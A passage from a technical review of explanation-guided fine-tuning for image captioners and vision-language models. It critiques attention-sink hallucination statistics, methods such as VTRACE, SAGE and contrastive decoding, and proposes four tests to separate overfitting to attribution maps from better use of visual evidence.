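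Shukla and Kira also link sinks to errors, reporting that 88.4% of hallucinations occurred within five steps after a sink. But they identify sinks from a fixed list of punctuation marks and words such as "and", not by measuring attention. If one token in seven were on that list, and these tokens were randomly placed, about 54% of all tokens would fall within five steps after one. The share is probably higher for object words, because captions contain lists such as "a plate, a cup and a fork". Without the same figure for correct object words, the 88.4% does not show that sinks predict errors.

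Other attribution methods have a related problem. Yuan and colleagues examined a case where Qwen3-VL-8B correctly counted two dogs in a picture. Neither of two earlier methods ranked any image patch in its top ten tokens, and much of the ranking consisted of answer-option letters, punctuation and words from the question. Their own method, VTRACE, placed seven image patches in the top ten, though this is partly due to how they designed the calibration step that balances image against text.

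Yuan and colleagues' main test is also weak evidence of whether the balance is right. It hides the image and the prompt, restores tokens in order of rank and measures how quickly the original response becomes likely again. Removing the calibration lowered the average score only from 0.610 to 0.602. A training method that rewards a larger image share therefore depends heavily on a quantity that such tests barely check.

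### Explaining the model's own mistakes

Explanation-guided fine-tuning can reinforce a captioner's own errors even when the explanation map is accurate. If a captioner writes "banana" for a yellow frisbee, an accurate map will highlight the frisbee, and a method that strengthens whatever the map highlights will make "banana" more likely. LRP-inference fine-tuning computes its explanation for the word the captioner predicts, and when the last layer is linear, its reweighting always raises that word's logit.

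The map could instead explain the word in the human caption. In the earlier three-feature example, a map for "frisbee" would give weights of 1.5 to the yellow colour, 1 to the hand and 2 to the round shape. The logit of "frisbee" would then rise from 1.5 to 2.75 while that of "banana" stayed at 2, so the model would predict "frisbee". But this would not necessarily improve the training, because exaggerating a mistake can strengthen the correction, provided that a human caption supplies the right word. The gradient for the link between yellow and "banana" would be about 0.9 times as large as in ordinary training, compared with 2.1 times when the map explains "banana".

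Methods that work during generation have no such caption. LIME's objective, for instance, favours relevance from the image without identifying the right word. Shukla and Kira's SAGE adds a check, but the check also relies on the model's own maps. Whenever the model writes a token from the list of sinks, SAGE takes these steps:

1. Pick out the nouns and adjectives written since the last sink.
2. Make one map from the sink's attention to the image, and another by applying Grad-CAM to the chosen words.
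3. Divide the area that both maps highlight by the area that at least one of them highlights.
4. If this overlap is large enough, strengthen attention to the image. Otherwise, spread the attention more widely.

For the frisbee, both maps could easily highlight the same round yellow object. The overlap would then be large, and SAGE would strengthen the attention behind the mistake. Shukla and Kira acknowledge that the overlap doesn't classify words as hallucinated or grounded. Agreement between two maps suggests that the model used the region they highlight, but doesn't show whether it recognised what was there.

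Subtracting an earlier prediction can have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues developed a decoding method that takes the layer where attention to the image varies most sharply from patch to patch, and contrasts its logits with the final ones:

z_new = z_final + α · (z_final − z_peak)

They reason that the wrong answer is already well established at that layer, so subtracting its logits should weaken it. If "yes" leads "no" by 3 at the peak layer and by 1 at the final layer, then with α = 1 the new lead is −1, and a false "yes" becomes "no". But if the lead grows from 1 to 3, the new lead is 5, and a false "yes" becomes more likely. The formula depends only on how the lead changes between the two layers, not on which answer is right.

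Yuan and colleagues provide some direct evidence from LVLMs that maps can faithfully explain wrong answers. Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, they compared how faithful VTRACE's maps were for right and wrong answers, using insertion scores (higher is better) and deletion scores (lower is better). When they restored or removed only image tokens, insertion was 0.644 for right answers and 0.636 for wrong ones, while deletion was 0.333 for right answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. When they ranked image and text tokens together, wrong answers scored slightly better on insertion (0.640 against 0.626) and slightly worse on deletion (0.176 against 0.171). The maps thus identified the evidence behind wrong answers almost as well as the evidence behind right ones. The benchmarks tested reasoning rather than captioning, but there is no obvious reason why captioning would be less prone to this problem.

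### Testing a fine-tuned captioner

Some evidence on captioners and LVLMs comes from using the same explanation method for training and evaluation. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that their HINT captioner's gradients matched the object outlines better, but the training had targeted those gradients. Allouche and Keshet likewise used AttnLRP, which LIME optimises, to measure LIME's effect on relevance. Their control with random tokens is more informative because it compared answers instead of maps, though only on yes-or-no questions.

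Four tests together could distinguish overfitting from better use of evidence. They require three captioners with the same starting point, training data and number of training steps. One trains normally, one with the real maps and one with random maps.

| Test | Result that suggests overfitting | Result that suggests better use of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score the captioner with an attribution method not used in training | The map improves only under the training method | The map improves under both methods |
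| Delete the regions that the captioner now highlights | The word stays about as likely as after deleting random regions | The word becomes much less likely |
| Repeat the training with random maps | Real maps improve the attribution scores, but the captions are no better than with random maps | Captions improve more with real maps |
| Use images that break the usual object pairings | The captioner still follows the pairing, or simply names the object less often everywhere | It invents fewer objects and still names the real ones |

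A second attribution method should have as little in common with the first as possible. In Heo and colleagues' tests, a penalty that pushed VGG19's LRP maps toward the frame of the image fooled only 0.8% of its Grad-CAM maps, so Grad-CAM would have exposed the manipulation. But when the penalty swapped the LRP maps for the elephant and the fire engine, 96.5% of the Grad-CAM maps were false too. LRP, Grad-CAM and plain gradients use related information, and a false map can carry over from one to another. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image, was harder to fool. Producing a convincing false map lowered VGG19's top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the five most probable) by around ten percentage points. Scores based on removing parts of the image would be even more independent.

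A deletion test should keep the earlier words fixed and measure the probability of the same word, instead of letting the captioner write a new sentence. It should also compare the newly highlighted region with a random region of the same size and with the region highlighted before fine-tuning. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.80. If it falls to 0.76 without the new region, 0.75 without a random region and 0.20 without the old region, the captioner is still using the old evidence. Methods such as VisFIS train on images with missing regions, so the model may have learned how to respond to them. Covering the regions differently, for example by blurring them, would help to rule this out.

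Adding noise to the parameters is not a good substitute for deletion. When Heo and colleagues added noise to a manipulated ResNet50, its accuracy changed in much the same way as the original model's, and most of the false maps remained.

Shuffling the scores within each map provides a random control that keeps the size of the penalty roughly the same but destroys the locations. A second control could use the map from another image, which preserves general habits such as highlighting the centre of the picture. Each version needs several training runs, since small differences between single runs may be chance. The clearest sign of overfitting is that real targets improve the captioner's maps more than random ones do, but don't improve its captions more. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering, where human maps gave better grounding scores than random maps but no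 greater gain in accuracy on VQA-CPv2.

**Unusual pairings.** This test includes cases where the image and the text don't support a word equally. For "fork", it needs pictures of plates of food with and without forks, as well as forks away from any food. Suppose a captioner mentions a fork for 90% of the plates that have one and 40% of those that don't. If fine-tuning changes these rates to 70% and 20%, the captioner invents fewer forks, but mostly because it uses the word less. Rates of 90% and 20% would show that it had become better at telling the two kinds of picture apart. Pictures of forks without plates test whether the captioner can get the word from the image when the text gives little support.

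The first two tests cannot detect self-confirmation. If the captioner calls a frisbee a banana, a second attribution method will also highlight the frisbee, and covering it will make "banana" less likely, as if the word were right. The images therefore need to include human-labeled objects that look like something else, and the test should check whether fine-tuning makes the wrong name more or less likely.

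The tests may also give conflicting results. If captions for unusual pictures improve more with real maps than with random ones, but the second attribution method shows no change, that method may have artefacts of its own. The captions should then count for more, because they show directly what the model does when the text and the image favour different words.
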